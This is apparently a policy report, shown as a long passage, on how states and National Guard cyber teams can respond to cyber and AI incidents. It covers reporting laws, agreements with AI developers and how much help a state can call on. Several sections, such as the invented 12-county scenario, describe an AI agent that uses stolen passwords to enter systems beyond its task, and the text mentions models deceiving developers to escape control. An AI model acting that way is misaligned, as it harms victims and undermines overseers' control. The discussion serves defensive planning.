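A state's plan should cover such failures even when nobody has broken in. Leiserson's testimony to Congress, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), discusses a technology outage alongside three cyber incidents. In both kinds of emergency, officials have to keep services running before they understand the cause.

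### AI facility incidents

The Guard can do least inside a developer's own systems. Even if a company invited a Guard team in, the team would have to learn an unfamiliar research system while the engineers who built it were already working on the problem.

NIST, NSA and CISA assign containment to developers, advising them to limit what agents can reach, send network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to block or shut down an agent quickly. State officials can ask whether a company has these controls and has tested them, but a Guard team can't supply those controls in an emergency.

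Cutting the power to a data centre is a poor substitute. It could take down unrelated services hosted there, such as a hospital's, and it might not stop an agent that is also running elsewhere. Officials should consider it only with the operator's advice, or if the operator has lost control and lives are at risk.

The Guard's useful work would be outside the company's building. If an escaped agent had entered local networks, Guard teams could help the victims as they would in any other intrusion by an agent. If thieves had stolen a model, the Guard could help state agencies look for unusual activity, though in the first days it might not be clear to anyone what to look for. In both cases, the state would depend on the company to alert it early.

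### What the law requires developers to report

State law guarantees such a call only in extreme cases. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force also demanded reports, in a statement that Curi and colleagues printed in full.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | White House statement |
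|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | October 2026 |
| What to report | "Critical safety incidents" | Safety incidents, largely on California's model | Incidents involving a company's models |
| Whom to tell | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The federal government, the organisations affected and the public |
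| How soon | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Immediately |

California's 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, so officials should check the current text before using its deadline in a plan.

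California's definition of an incident is a bigger problem than its deadline, because it might not cover an agent that entered a dozen county networks and copied files. Stealing a model or losing control of one counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

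The Hugging Face intrusion didn't fit either. According to GovAI, California officials said it fell below the mandatory threshold. GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

Under the state laws, incident reports also go to a state office rather than the victim, so that office would have to warn the county. The reporting deadline runs only from when the developer discovers or confirms the incident, so even a one-day deadline would not have got a warning about the false homicide tip to Philadelphia's police before late September.

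The White House statement is broader. In it, the White House calls notification "not optional" and expects companies to cooperate with state as well as federal law enforcement. But the statement includes no penalties, and federal officials were still designing a reporting process in mid-October. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said at the end of November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

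Companies also have a reason to withhold information. Hoefer notes that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. A state that wants early warnings could ask companies to make a short first call with only the facts a victim needs and explain the causes later.

### What to agree with developers beforehand

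Because the laws leave these gaps, a state should make its own agreements with the main developers before an incident. No state seems to have published such an agreement. Virginia has the closest thing to a state procedure. After the October disclosures, Spanberger ordered a statewide plan for AI-related cyberattacks and regular briefings with AI companies, according to StateScoop's *Virginia governor orders statewide plan to address AI cyberattacks* (2026). Virginia could use those briefings to negotiate agreements with developers.

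The state's technology agency should sign the agreement, not the Guard. Developers then have one civilian contact whether or not the governor calls out a team, and the agency can pass on what Guard members need. It should cover at least these points:

- *A contact who answers at any hour.* The person who picks up must be able to reach the engineers who can act. The state should give the developer a number too, and keep an up-to-date list of contacts for every county, since Anthropic had trouble reaching one of its three victims. Both sides should test the numbers several times a year.
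- *Log preservation on request.* The developer should promise to stop deleting relevant records as soon as the state calls, including what the agent did, which systems it contacted and who was running it. It can keep the records itself while lawyers decide what it may hand over. A customer's identity may require a court order, but preserving the record shouldn't.
- *A way to stop an agent.* The agreement should say who can order a shutdown, what evidence they need and how long it normally takes. It should distinguish between stopping one session, closing one customer's account and withdrawing a whole model, because the last could disrupt hospitals and other users who have nothing to do with the incident.
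- *A list of affected systems.* The developer should send a first list within hours, correct it as the search continues, and confirm in writing when the agent has stopped.

A state can take its remaining questions from those that Greg Casar, a US representative from Texas, sent to Anthropic in August 2026 after its first disclosure. The questions his office published include when the models gained access, when the company fully stopped them, and what data they accessed, kept or exposed. A follow-up letter from his office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several others, such as whether the three incidents were the only ones. A county administrator who phones without an agreement should not expect fuller answers than a member of Congress received.

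Federal guidance supports part of this. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to create channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, and to run drills. Since the guidance is voluntary, a state that buys AI services has more leverage if it makes the four promises a condition of purchase, much as Texas arranged its security contract before the 2019 attack.

However they are drafted, these agreements can't help if someone runs an agent on their own computers using a model that anyone can download, because the model's developer has no logs of what the agent did and no way to stop it. Responders would have to treat the case as an ordinary intrusion and ask the company that hosts the computers to shut them down.

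### An invented incident: one agent in 12 counties

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to collect property records. The agent finds stolen passwords for a software supplier's maintenance account and, early one Saturday, uses them to enter systems in 12 of the supplier's 30 customer counties. The state has agreements with developers, a draft order for the governor and 20 Guard members available.

| Hour | What happens | The Guard's part |
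|---|---|---|
| 0 | Detection software in one county flags logins through the maintenance account. A technician disables the account and saves the logs. | None |
| 1 | A second county's dispatch screens freeze. Dispatchers switch to paper, and the county calls the state duty officer. | Full-time staff check who is available |
| 2 | The state technology agency sees the same account in both reports and takes the lead. It tells all 30 counties to disable the account. | A planner joins the call |
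| 3 | Phone calls turn up five more victims, one of which has also lost dispatch. An eighth county says it is unaffected. | Members get a warning to prepare |
| 4 | The logs show thousands of rapid requests and no ransom note. The agency suspects an agent and calls the developers with times and network addresses. The governor signs the order. | 20 members start state active duty |
| 6 | One developer finds a matching session, stops the agent and preserves its logs. Its list has 12 counties, including the one that said it was unaffected. | Team leaders study the list |
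| 8 | The agency ranks the victims. Two have lost dispatch, three others have no technical staff, and seven can manage with advice by phone. | Four teams of four get assignments, and four members stay in reserve |
| 10 | Officials in four counties have signed consent forms. A contractor takes the fifth. | Teams reach the two counties without dispatch |
| 12 | The agency's director tells the public which services are down and what officials don't yet know. | Teams supply facts |
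| 18 | One dispatch centre is working again. | Members test the system with county staff |
| 24 | The second centre is working. All 12 counties are replacing passwords and searching for hidden accounts. | Two teams stay on to monitor, and two continue repairs |

Officials make the most useful decision at hour 2, before they know the cause. They disable one account across 30 counties, which takes only a phone call and is right whether a criminal, an AI agent or a careless employee is using the account. Waiting until hour 4 for better evidence of an AI agent would give the intruder two more hours.

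The developer's list changes the response most. Without it, the state would know of seven victims and believe a false assurance from an eighth. The agent would also still be running, so Guard members might spend their first day removing it from accounts instead of restoring dispatch.

Stopping the agent at hour 6 doesn't end the incident, because someone stole those passwords before the agent found them and may still have them. Even though the developer has confirmed the shutdown, the counties need new passwords and a search for other intruders, which is ordinary work for a Guard team. Keeping all 20 members for six days would cost the state $51,000 at the earlier rate. The state should also ask the developer where the agent found the passwords.

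Expecting an answer within six hours is optimistic. In July 2026, Anthropic told its victims four days after starting its review. The same delay here would push the answer to Wednesday morning. By then the teams would have spent most of their deployment in the counties that phoned first, which may not be the ones that needed them most.

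## Working out how much help a state can really call on

The invented 12-county incident assumed that 20 Guard members could start work on a Saturday morning. A planner can't tell from a roster how many people will be available, because some of those listed will be in training, away on federal duty or busy defending their own employers.

Minnesota is a good state to practise on because it publishes its figures. In January 2026 the Minnesota National Guard reported 45 part-time responders, with 40 in its cyber protection team and five in its defensive cyberspace operations element. The coordination cell's four full-time members bring the force to about 50. About 90% of the force have full-time civilian jobs. Specialist training takes about seven months to two years.

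### How many places 45 people can help

The number of Guard members needed per site can vary widely. In August 2019, Texas used nearly 40 Guard members for 23 sites, or about 1.7 per site. At that ratio, Minnesota's roster of 45 could cover about 26 sites. But Saint Paul alone drew 34 Guard members, three-quarters of the roster if they all came from it.

The Texas ratio overstates how many places Guard members can cover, because contractors and Texas A&M staff did much of the repair work. Guard teams apparently went to only seven places, or almost six members per place, including any who stayed at headquarters. At that rate, Minnesota could cover about eight places. The number of people needed also depends on the size of each network. Four people rebuilt most of a Texas city's network of fewer than 100 computers, while Saint Paul had thousands of devices.

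A better estimate starts with how many people turn up and then divides them into teams. Here the teams have four members, enough for a small city:

| Share of Minnesota's 45 who come | People | Places covered by day only | Places covered day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45 | 11 | 5 |
| About three-quarters | 34 | 8 | 4 |
| About half | 22 | 5 | 2 |
| About three in ten | 13 | 3 | 1 |

The last three rows, read from the bottom up, match the Saint Paul mission's strength at the start, after the first reinforcements, and in total. The figure of 13 is a cautious guide to first-day availability, because the Guard may have been able to send more people than the city needed at that point.

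Most repairs can wait until morning, but someone has to watch for intruders overnight, and a dispatch centre may need help at any hour. Long days can make up for a shortage of people for a while. In the City of Saint Paul's letter of thanks to legislators, the mayor described a Guard major who stayed after a 16-hour day to fix a police officer's in-car computer. A plan shouldn't rely on such long days for two weeks. Covering four posts day and night takes eight people working 12-hour shifts, or nine or ten if everyone takes one day off in seven.

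The length of each response changes the answer even more. Twenty-two people serving for two weeks provide 308 person-days. The small Texas city took about 24 person-days (four people for six days), Jackson County took roughly 120, and Saint Paul took between 330 and 500. So 308 person-days could cover about 12 small cities, two rural counties or most of a response the size of Saint Paul's. Much of that range comes from how thorough the work was, since the Guard also redesigned Jackson County's network. In a widespread incident, the state should tell its teams at the start to restore only essential services, or the first few victims will use up all the available person-days.

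### People who are already defending something

Most members of a Guard cyber unit are useful because they do similar work in civilian life, so other organisations also depend on them. Stefanie Horvath, Saint Paul's information security chief, also belonged to the Guard's cyber unit, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune. Calling up Horvath during the attack on the city would have increased the Guard's headcount without giving the city another defender, because Horvath already worked there.

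The same thing can happen with private employers. Before the 2018 elections, Washington State had Guard members on call whose day jobs were at Amazon and Microsoft, according to Lawfare's *The Hybrid Benefits of the National Guard*. These companies would be the busiest in many large incidents. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage in November 2026 that cut many government organisations off from their email, and some from shared files. In an outage like that, a governor and an employer might both want the same engineer.

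Calling up a hospital's security chief to help a county takes a responder away from the hospital. If the same attack has reached both, this is probably a bad trade, because the chief knows the hospital's network but not the county's.

The Guard can avoid most of this by asking its members, in confidence, who employs them, whether they defend a hospital, utility or government, and who could cover for them. It should then count defenders who have no cover only for emergencies that don't affect their employer. It needs to ask every year because people change jobs.

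Training makes a few more people unavailable. If one member in ten leaves each year and replacements need seven months to two years to qualify, between three and nine of Minnesota's 45 posts will be held by people still in training. Minnesota doesn't say whether its 45 includes them.

These reductions can be put together for a widespread incident. The rates are guesses, and a state should replace them with its own:

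1. Start with 45 people on the roster.
2. Take away five who are still in training, leaving 40.
3. Take away ten whose employers the incident has also hit, leaving 30.
4. Assume that two-thirds of those can report within 24 hours, leaving 20.

So a list of 45 names might yield 20 available people, or five teams of four. The third step is the least certain and matters most in an AI incident, because an agent or a faulty model could affect many employers at once. But ransomware in a single city would leave most of those ten available.

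### Losing the team to federal duty

Minnesota's coordination cell has to prepare the same force for state and federal missions. In a 2019 Defense Department story by Cronk, the Guard's chief said that cyber units can do their homeland work "when they're not mobilized". The Guard doesn't seem to publish how often mobilisation leaves a state without its cyber team.

The Maryland squadron, which mobilises for six months in every three years, can serve as a rough guide. If Minnesota's protection team followed that cycle, the state would have 45 responders for two and a half years and then five for six months. The average is about 38, but planning for that number would leave the state short while the team is away, so it needs a separate plan for those months. A disputed federal call-up would have the same effect with less warning.

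Routine mobilisations usually come with notice, so this loss is easier to manage than the others. The adjutant general can tell the state's technology agency the dates, and the agency can arrange for a contractor or a neighbouring state's team to cover them. The gap will be longer than the mobilisation because members also need time to prepare and to return to their jobs afterwards.

### How often governors have called

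The best historical measure of demand is five years old. *How Often Does the National Guard Respond to Cyberattacks?* (Clarke, 2021), written for the think tank Third Way, reports that governors had called on the Guard for cyber help at least 41 times since 2018. Of these, 23 were for ransomware, 17 for election security and one for both. Local governments were the victims in eight of the ransomware cases and school systems in seven.

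The ransomware cases averaged about seven a year nationwide from February 2018 to June 2021, or one per state every seven years. Actual demand varies widely between states. North Carolina had eight call-ups of all kinds and Louisiana had four. Minnesota's unit had no call-ups for a cyberattack in its first eight years but has had two since July 2025.

Clarke relied on public information, so the count is a minimum. It also leaves out requests that governors refused and incidents that victims handled without asking for help. Because it measures how often governors called up the Guard, it is a poor guide to how many places needed help at once. The August 2019 attack in Texas had 23 victims but presumably counts as one call-up.

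Nobody seems to have published a newer national count. When Saint Paul was attacked in 2025, StateScoop still cited the 2021 figure. The Guard says it activated more than 400 cyber specialists in 2025, which suggests substantial demand, but that is a number of people, so a planner can't compare it with Clarke's 41.

There is reason to expect more requests. Randy Rose of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps state and local governments with cybersecurity, told Quinlan that monthly disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 in October 2026. Rose attributed the rise to more people and better AI tools looking for flaws, and said that attackers can't practically exploit about 90% of them. But if that share has stayed the same, the number they can exploit has also roughly quadrupled.

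Local governments have few people to deal with security flaws. In a 2024 survey cited in StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), 80% of local respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. This doesn't prove that call-ups will quadruple, since a flaw that a town patches in time causes no emergency. For planning, it seems reasonable to treat the 2021 rate as a minimum.

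### Borrowing people from other states

A state that runs short of people or equipment in an emergency can ask other states for help through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC). The governor of the requesting state declares an emergency, the two states agree on what to send, and the receiving state normally pays the costs. The compact also covers issues such as liability and the recognition of professional licences, so states don't have to negotiate these each time.

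Five neighbours sending eight people each would give Minnesota 40 more responders, nearly doubling its roster. That could work well for an attack on one city or state. It would be much less dependable if an AI agent had entered networks across the country, because the compact lets each state keep what it needs to protect itself. Few governors would send away their only cyber team while their own state was also at risk.

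There is also little evidence of how quickly EMAC can bring in cyber teams. Workers from other states helped Colorado rebuild machines in 2018, but by then Colorado's technicians had fought the ransomware for more than a week. PubKGroup reports that the National Governors Association supported proposals in a defence bill that would make it easier for Guard cyber units to respond across state lines, which suggests that governors found the existing arrangements too hard to use.

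Two states can arrange much of this before an incident by agreeing on the price, the skills in a standard team and the form that a victim signs, and then practising with a short-notice request. They could start with remote help, since an analyst in Wisconsin can read a Minnesota county's logs without travelling and switch back to work for Wisconsin the same night if needed. I would be wary of any plan that counts on a neighbour's people in the first 24 hours.

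### Full-time teams, equipment and exercises

California has dealt with the problem of Guard members' civilian jobs by paying people to do this work full-time. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it had nearly 50 full-time members on state active duty as well as three traditional Guard cyber units, according to Reserve & National Guard Magazine. The full-time members responded to incidents, checked state agencies' security and helped defend the state government's network.

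The commander of California's military cyber experts said they had taken part in more than 386 incident response missions in a year. That is over nine times Clarke's national count for more than three years, so the two counts clearly measure different things. California's experts averaged more than one mission a day, so most missions must have been small, and many may have needed only one or two people for a few hours. A full-time team can take on problems too small to justify calling part-time members away from their jobs, and may stop some of those problems from becoming large.

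This is expensive for a smaller state. At the $250 a day in pay used earlier, 50 people would cost about $4.6 million a year, and a team of eight would cost $730,000. Eight people could still make a large difference on the first day of a response, when Minnesota had 13 in Saint Paul. They would also know the counties' staff and networks before an incident. California can't send all 50 of its people to an emergency because they have daily security work, so another state should count only those it could release.

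Keeping equipment ready, as Minnesota does, is a cheaper improvement that can shorten each job without adding people. The team in the small Texas city lost time carrying USB drives from desk to desk. If imaging equipment had cut that job from six days to four, the same four people could have helped three cities in the twelve days they would otherwise have needed for two.

Exercises improve skills and show leaders where the gaps are. Cyber Shield 2026 brought more than 1,000 people from 44 states and territories and 23 partner countries to Arkansas for two weeks in July. Ramirez-Rodriguez reports that they practised on both office networks and the industrial control systems that run power and water plants. This helps prepare them to respond to an AI agent that reaches a water utility, where a responder's mistake could stop the pumps.

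Cyber Shield provides less evidence about availability, because participants had months to arrange time off and organisers spent more than a year planning the event. Leaders used it to assess teams, but they don't appear to have published the results. A state could learn more about how many members it can call on by phoning all of them without warning on a weekday morning and asking how soon each could arrive.

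### Access to defensive AI tools

AI tools could let the same number of people do more. States can now get advanced ones fairly easily, though mostly from the companies that make them.

The federal promise is vaguer. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would help state and local authorities, among others, get cybersecurity tools. Where appropriate, these tools include "covered frontier models", which are AI models that the NSA's director designates because of their advanced cyber capabilities. The order creates no right to access these tools and depends on available funding.

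CISA was hardly ahead of the states at the time. According to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency had received full access to Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, only about a week before the article and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a CISA official promised binding directives soon, but those were for federal agencies. There seems to be no public record of a state receiving a covered model because of the order.

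Companies have been more specific:

- *Anthropic's credits.* In June the company offered up to $15 million in credits, with as much as $100,000 for each smaller government. California and Texas joined. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) put the limit at 100 members and described the model on offer as Mythos. But StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* says the credits were for publicly available models and that the programme was separate from the one for Mythos Preview. The second account is more detailed and probably right.
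- *OpenAI's discount.* Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified government body qualifies for Daybreak Blue, its advanced access for cyber defenders, at half price from October 2026 to the end of 2028. Governments can also request Daybreak Red, which covers more sensitive work such as testing whether an attack would succeed, at the normal price.
- *Anthropic's verified access.* In October Anthropic (2026) opened its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to security teams that qualify, with fewer automatic blocks on their work. Teams apply for one of three levels of access.

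OpenAI is also working with the Center for Internet Security on a pilot for state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Participants use OpenAI's technology to find and confirm vulnerabilities, decide which to fix first and help fix them. The Center for Internet Security (2026) announced the pilot in September and plans to publish guidance and lessons. The center has not yet reported any results, and OpenAI has not said how many defenders are in the first group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak*.

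The tools' value before an incident is fairly clear. Anthropic says one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. But someone still has to fix them, and a county with one technician may already have more warnings than it can handle. That county would probably benefit more from help sorting and fixing the problems it already knows about than from finding more.

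During an incident, AI should be most useful for reading logs, examining malware and writing scripts to repair many machines. It can't check an employee's identity at a desk or drive a replacement server to a rural sheriff's office. If a quarter of a team's work is analysis and AI halves the time that analysis takes, the whole job takes 12.5% less time, so 22 people can do the work of about 25. If analysis is three-quarters of the job, as it might be after an agent intrusion, the same 22 can do the work of about 35.

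Teams need accounts with AI services, and training in how to use them, before an emergency. They also need a second AI supplier, because a developer dealing with a runaway agent might restrict the same model that responders are using. The victim's consent form should name any AI service that will receive its logs, and the team has to be able to work without an AI service if the victim refuses.

### Measuring readiness

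A state can judge its readiness with four numbers:

| Measure | How to count it | What past responses achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to arrival | From the victim's formal request until the first member starts work | Saint Paul: a few hours. Jackson County: seven days |
| People at 24 hours | Trained members at work, leaving out anyone whose employer needs them | Saint Paul: 13 |
| People at 72 hours | The same count two days later | No published figure for Saint Paul, which had 22 after six days |
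| Sites supported at once | Places with a working team on the same day | Texas: apparently seven |

Measuring response time from the request matters because a later start would hide delays like Jackson County's week of paperwork. Connecticut's Guard was much faster, responding to a September 2020 ransomware attack on Hartford less than 12 hours after the city asked, according to *Connecticut Guard members respond to Hartford cyberattack* (Pytlik, 2020). The attack affected about 300 servers and 3,500 computers, and the schools opened one day late. A Connecticut general said the state could call on as many as 100 people, but that is a roster figure, and Pytlik, a Guard officer, doesn't say how many went to Hartford.

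The number of sites a state can support at once is the hardest figure to test and the easiest to overstate. Each site needs its own team leader, vehicle and equipment, so a state with 20 responders and two equipment kits may be able to support only two sites properly. Drills should send teams to several counties on the same day, and at least one drill should fall on a holiday weekend.

The state can then compare the results with the incidents it worries about. The hypothetical attack on 12 counties required 16 people, in four teams of four, at work within 24 hours and four more in reserve. A state that could call up only 13 people, the number Minnesota had in Saint Paul, would fill three teams with one person left over and would have to find the fourth team elsewhere.

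## Comparing the Guard with civilian reserves, contractors and federal help

A state that is one team short could turn to a civilian cyber reserve, a contractor, a university, one of its own agencies or the federal government. This table roughly compares these options for a typical state. The rows on speed and public acceptance are the least certain.

| | Guard team | Civilian reserve | Contractor | State or university team | Federal agencies |
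|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to a week | Probably a day or more | Hours with a contract, days without | Hours, if staff are on duty | Quick advice; visits uncertain |
| Cost | Pay and travel during the mission | Low, as training is often unpaid | Highest daily rate | Salaries all year | Usually free to the victim |
| Skills | Repairs and hunting for intruders | Vary with the volunteers | Forensics and recovery | Monitoring, advice and malware analysis | Investigation and malware analysis |
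| Legal authority | Governor's order and owner's consent | State law and owner's consent | Contract with the owner | State law and owner's consent | Owner's consent, or a warrant in a criminal case |
| Sites at once | About five with 20 people | Depends on who comes | Depends on the firm's other clients | Many remotely, few in person | Few in person |
| Liability | State or federal government, depending on status | State law often limits claims | The contract usually caps claims | State law often limits claims | Federal law limits claims |
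| Knowledge of AI systems | Mostly from members' civilian jobs | Mostly from members' civilian jobs | Varies by firm | Strongest at research universities | Strongest at the federal AI testing centre |
| Public acceptance | Uniforms may reassure or alarm people | Probably high | High, apart from the bill | Probably high | Depends on trust in Washington |

Nobody seems to have polled residents on whether they mind soldiers repairing a city's computers. In Saint Paul, critics complained about secrecy rather than the Guard. Attitudes may differ where the Guard has done more divisive work. The Ohio Adjutant General's Department's *Annual Report for State Fiscal Year 2026 / Federal Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists patrols in Washington, D.C., among the Ohio Guard's work that year, and residents who opposed them may be warier of Guard members working in city hall.

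### Civilian cyber reserves

A civilian cyber reserve is a group of computer security workers who agree in advance to help public bodies in an emergency. The Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps started in 2013 and had about 100 volunteers five years later. At first they could respond only after the governor declared an emergency. This rule suited a reserve poorly, because a town with 30 infected computers may need three volunteers for a weekend but hardly justifies a state of emergency. A 2017 state law removed the condition and protected volunteers from most lawsuits unless they are grossly negligent.

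Ohio's reserve is larger and closer to the military. In October 2019, Governor Mike DeWine signed the law creating it. Early on, it had about 50 members in groups based in Cleveland, Columbus and Cincinnati, according to DVIDS's *Ohio Cyber Reserve members train to assist with cybersecurity issues*. By mid-2026 it had 225, according to the Ohio Adjutant General's Department. That is five times Minnesota's roster of part-time Guard responders.

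Much of the reserve's legal structure comes from the Guard. The reserve belongs to the state's organised militia under the adjutant general, but its members serve as civilians, according to FindLaw's *Ohio Revised Code Title LIX. Veterans Military Affairs § 5922.01* (2024). They train without pay and are paid when the governor orders them to state active duty. The governor can send them to protect state and local governments or critical infrastructure, or to help a business or private citizen who asks, according to Justia's *2020 Ohio Revised Code* (2020). The power to help businesses could matter in an AI incident, because an AI agent that enters a county's network may also enter its suppliers' networks.

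The Ohio Cyber Reserve first deployed in early 2021, when a single member joined Guard members and state staff helping a government agency, which Ohio did not name, with a breach and a ransom demand. Beougher (2021), in *Ohio Cyber Reserve member deployed in cybersecurity response*, describes it as the first time a reserve member had served on state active duty. Placing one civilian specialist in a Guard team may be a better use of a reserve than it sounds, especially if that person works with AI systems and nobody in the Guard does. The reserve has been busier since, and the adjutant general singled out its quick response in the Ohio Adjutant General's Department's *Annual Report for Federal Fiscal Year 2024 ~ State Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

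Wisconsin's volunteer response teams come under its emergency management agency, which is part of the same department as the Guard. Texas set up a volunteer incident response team by law in 2021. The state can send the team's members when an attack hits several participating organizations or the governor declares a disaster, but each volunteer can refuse, so planners can't know how many will come until the state asks.

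One clear advantage of reserves over the Guard is that they can stay with the state when the president takes its Guard cyber units for a federal mission. Ohio's cyber reserve, for example, is part of a state defence force, and Section 109 of Title 32 bars the federal government from calling such a force into the armed forces.

Civilian reserves share the Guard's main weakness, because their members defend other organisations during the week. A large reserve may also look stronger than it is. Ohio's State Defense Force has no full-time unit staff, so somebody else has to keep the equipment ready and the phone list current. A state that counts volunteers as responders should test how quickly they turn up, as it would with the Guard.

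Deployments are harder to compare than membership because one state may count a phone call that another would not. I would give more weight to how many people reached a site within a day than to any state's total "responses".

### Response contracts and cyber insurance

A contractor is often the fastest help for a single victim. Saint Paul had a private firm at work within about a day of the first alert, before it asked for the Guard. Good firms investigate intrusions every week, so they are also likely to be better than a part-time team at working out what happened.

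The drawback of contractors is their price. A responder who charges $350 an hour and works ten hours a day would cost $3,500 a day, more than eight times the $425 assumed earlier for a Guard member. The 280 person-days in the earlier example would cost $980,000 instead of $119,000. That rate makes sense for forensic work but not for installing software on thousands of computers.

The other drawback is that a firm sells the same experts to many clients, so a promise of "priority support" may not bring help quickly if 30 clients call on the same morning. The contract should set a minimum number of people, a maximum arrival time and the number of sites the firm will support at once. The state could also open the contract to every county, as Texas did before its 2019 attack.

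A contract that covers AI incidents needs two more clauses. One should require the firm to disclose whether it works for any major AI developer, because it might have to investigate its own client. The other should require it to name the staff who can interpret an AI agent's logs, because a security firm's excellent ransomware investigators may never have seen such logs.

Cyber insurance can pay for much of this, and many insurers offer a telephone line that connects victims with a lawyer and an approved response firm. A small county without technical staff may do best to call that line first. But insurance doesn't guarantee that a firm will be available, and a widespread attack would send many policyholders to the same few firms.

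Cover will also depend on the kind of AI incident. Many policies insure against unauthorised access, which should include an intrusion by an AI agent, whatever the reason for it. A policy may not cover a faulty call-sorting system, because nobody broke in, unless the county bought cover for system failures. Since 2023, the Lloyd's market has also required its insurers to exclude some attacks by foreign governments from cyber policies. Before renewing, a county should ask its insurer whether its policy covers each of the four kinds of AI incident and get the answers in writing.

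### University teams and Texas Cyber Command

Texas A&M helped with analysis and repairs in 2019, and Texas has since paid universities to run regional security centres that monitor networks for local governments. Supervised students do some of the work. The centres watch many small networks cheaply and train people the state may later hire. Universities also employ AI researchers, who are scarce in county government and probably in the Guard.

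Universities with strong cybersecurity research are not necessarily set up to respond to incidents. The Commonwealth Cyber Initiative (2025), for example, connects 47 institutions in Virginia for workforce development, innovation and research. A state that wants people from such a network at short notice needs an agreement on who can leave a class or laboratory (including during exams), who pays them and who insures them.

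Texas also has a permanent civilian agency, the San Antonio-based Texas Cyber Command, which its legislature created in 2025 with about $135 million. The law gave it an incident response unit, a threat intelligence centre and a forensics laboratory, and moved the state technology agency's cybersecurity work to it.

Texas Cyber Command could take over the coordinating role that the technology agency had in 2019, with more specialists of its own. The handover is the likely weak point, because a county official with an old plan may still call the technology agency. Texas should keep both phone numbers running for a while and make sure that either office can start a response. Texas Cyber Command would still need Guard teams or contractors if 23 places needed repairs at once, since a permanent agency is unlikely to keep that many people on standby.

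### California's AI Cyber Defense Program

Governor Gavin Newsom announced California's programme on 10 August 2026. Hernandez (2026) calls it an executive order in *New California AI Cyber Defense Program*, but the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) describes directions to state agencies that build on earlier executive orders.

The programme is part of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for cyber threats and incidents. It is meant to use AI to find vulnerabilities, strengthen networks and respond to incidents. Newsom also told agencies to give local governments and infrastructure operators more access to advanced defences, and every state agency must appoint an AI cybersecurity officer. These officers may help most when an AI service fails, because each agency will have a named person who should know which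 AI systems it uses.

Newsom's announcement does not mention the Guard. However, the Governor of California's *Newsom Administration Announces First Multi-year Cybersecurity Roadmap* (2021) lists the Guard's parent body, the California Military Department, as one of the center's four main partners, so the Guard is not excluded. California also has the full-time Guard members described earlier, and state law brings in public universities, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, according to Counsel Stack's copy. The programme therefore has people to call on, but Newsom has not publicly said when it should call the Guard.

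Suisun City's experience shows how California might respond to an attack without the Guard. The city shut down its network after an attack on 7 August, three days before the announcement, and its council declared a local emergency. According to Hernandez, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the state's emergency office were helping to assess the breach and preserve evidence. An attack on one city probably didn't need soldiers, but the case is little evidence of what would happen if ten cities asked for help on the same day.

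Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* lists gaps in the state's capabilities, including the lack of a strong exercise programme for joint operations and of a laboratory covering the industrial systems of every sector. Such exercises and a laboratory would matter more than another AI tool if an AI agent reached a water plant, because people from several agencies would have to work together on unfamiliar equipment.

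### Virginia's Executive Directive 6

Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Virginia's directive on 23 October 2026. It requires the secretary of public safety and homeland security to set up a Cyber Consortium, which must adopt one plan for preventing and responding to cyberattacks and another for strengthening infrastructure. Potomac Local News' *Virginia orders plans to address artificial intelligence cyber threats* (2026) reports that the directive sets no budget or deadline.

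The directive separately requires Virginia's AI Task Force to send an independent team to look for privacy and security weaknesses across the state's connected data systems. Spanberger had created the task force five weeks earlier and called it "rapid-response" in *Executive Order 22* (Governor of Virginia, 2026). A planning unit supports the task force, so the term seems to mean fast policy work. County officials shouldn't rely on the task force for emergency repairs.

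The directive is unusual because it covers risks beyond today's attacks. Its title, as given in the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions*, includes "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help build more capable AI systems. Virginia plans to assess that risk with universities and other states. This could help it prepare for an incident at an AI developer, where ordinary ransomware plans are of little use.

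The Governor of Virginia's description of the consortium mentions public safety leaders, emergency managers, state agencies, universities and companies, but does not name the Guard. Leaving the Guard out of the new plan would waste some of the practice it already has. In August 2025, Guard members and the volunteer Virginia Defense Force tested the state's existing cyber response plan in an exercise about electric cooperatives, according to *Cyber operators train for response, mitigation at Cyber Fortress 25* (Puryear, 2025).

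In *Executive Order 19* (2026), Virginia Governor Spanberger asks officials to combine planning, logistics and exercises for every kind of disaster in one framework. The consortium could easily include the Guard's role in that framework and add the AI questions of who contacts the developer and who decides whether the Guard is needed.

### What federal agencies can offer in late 2026

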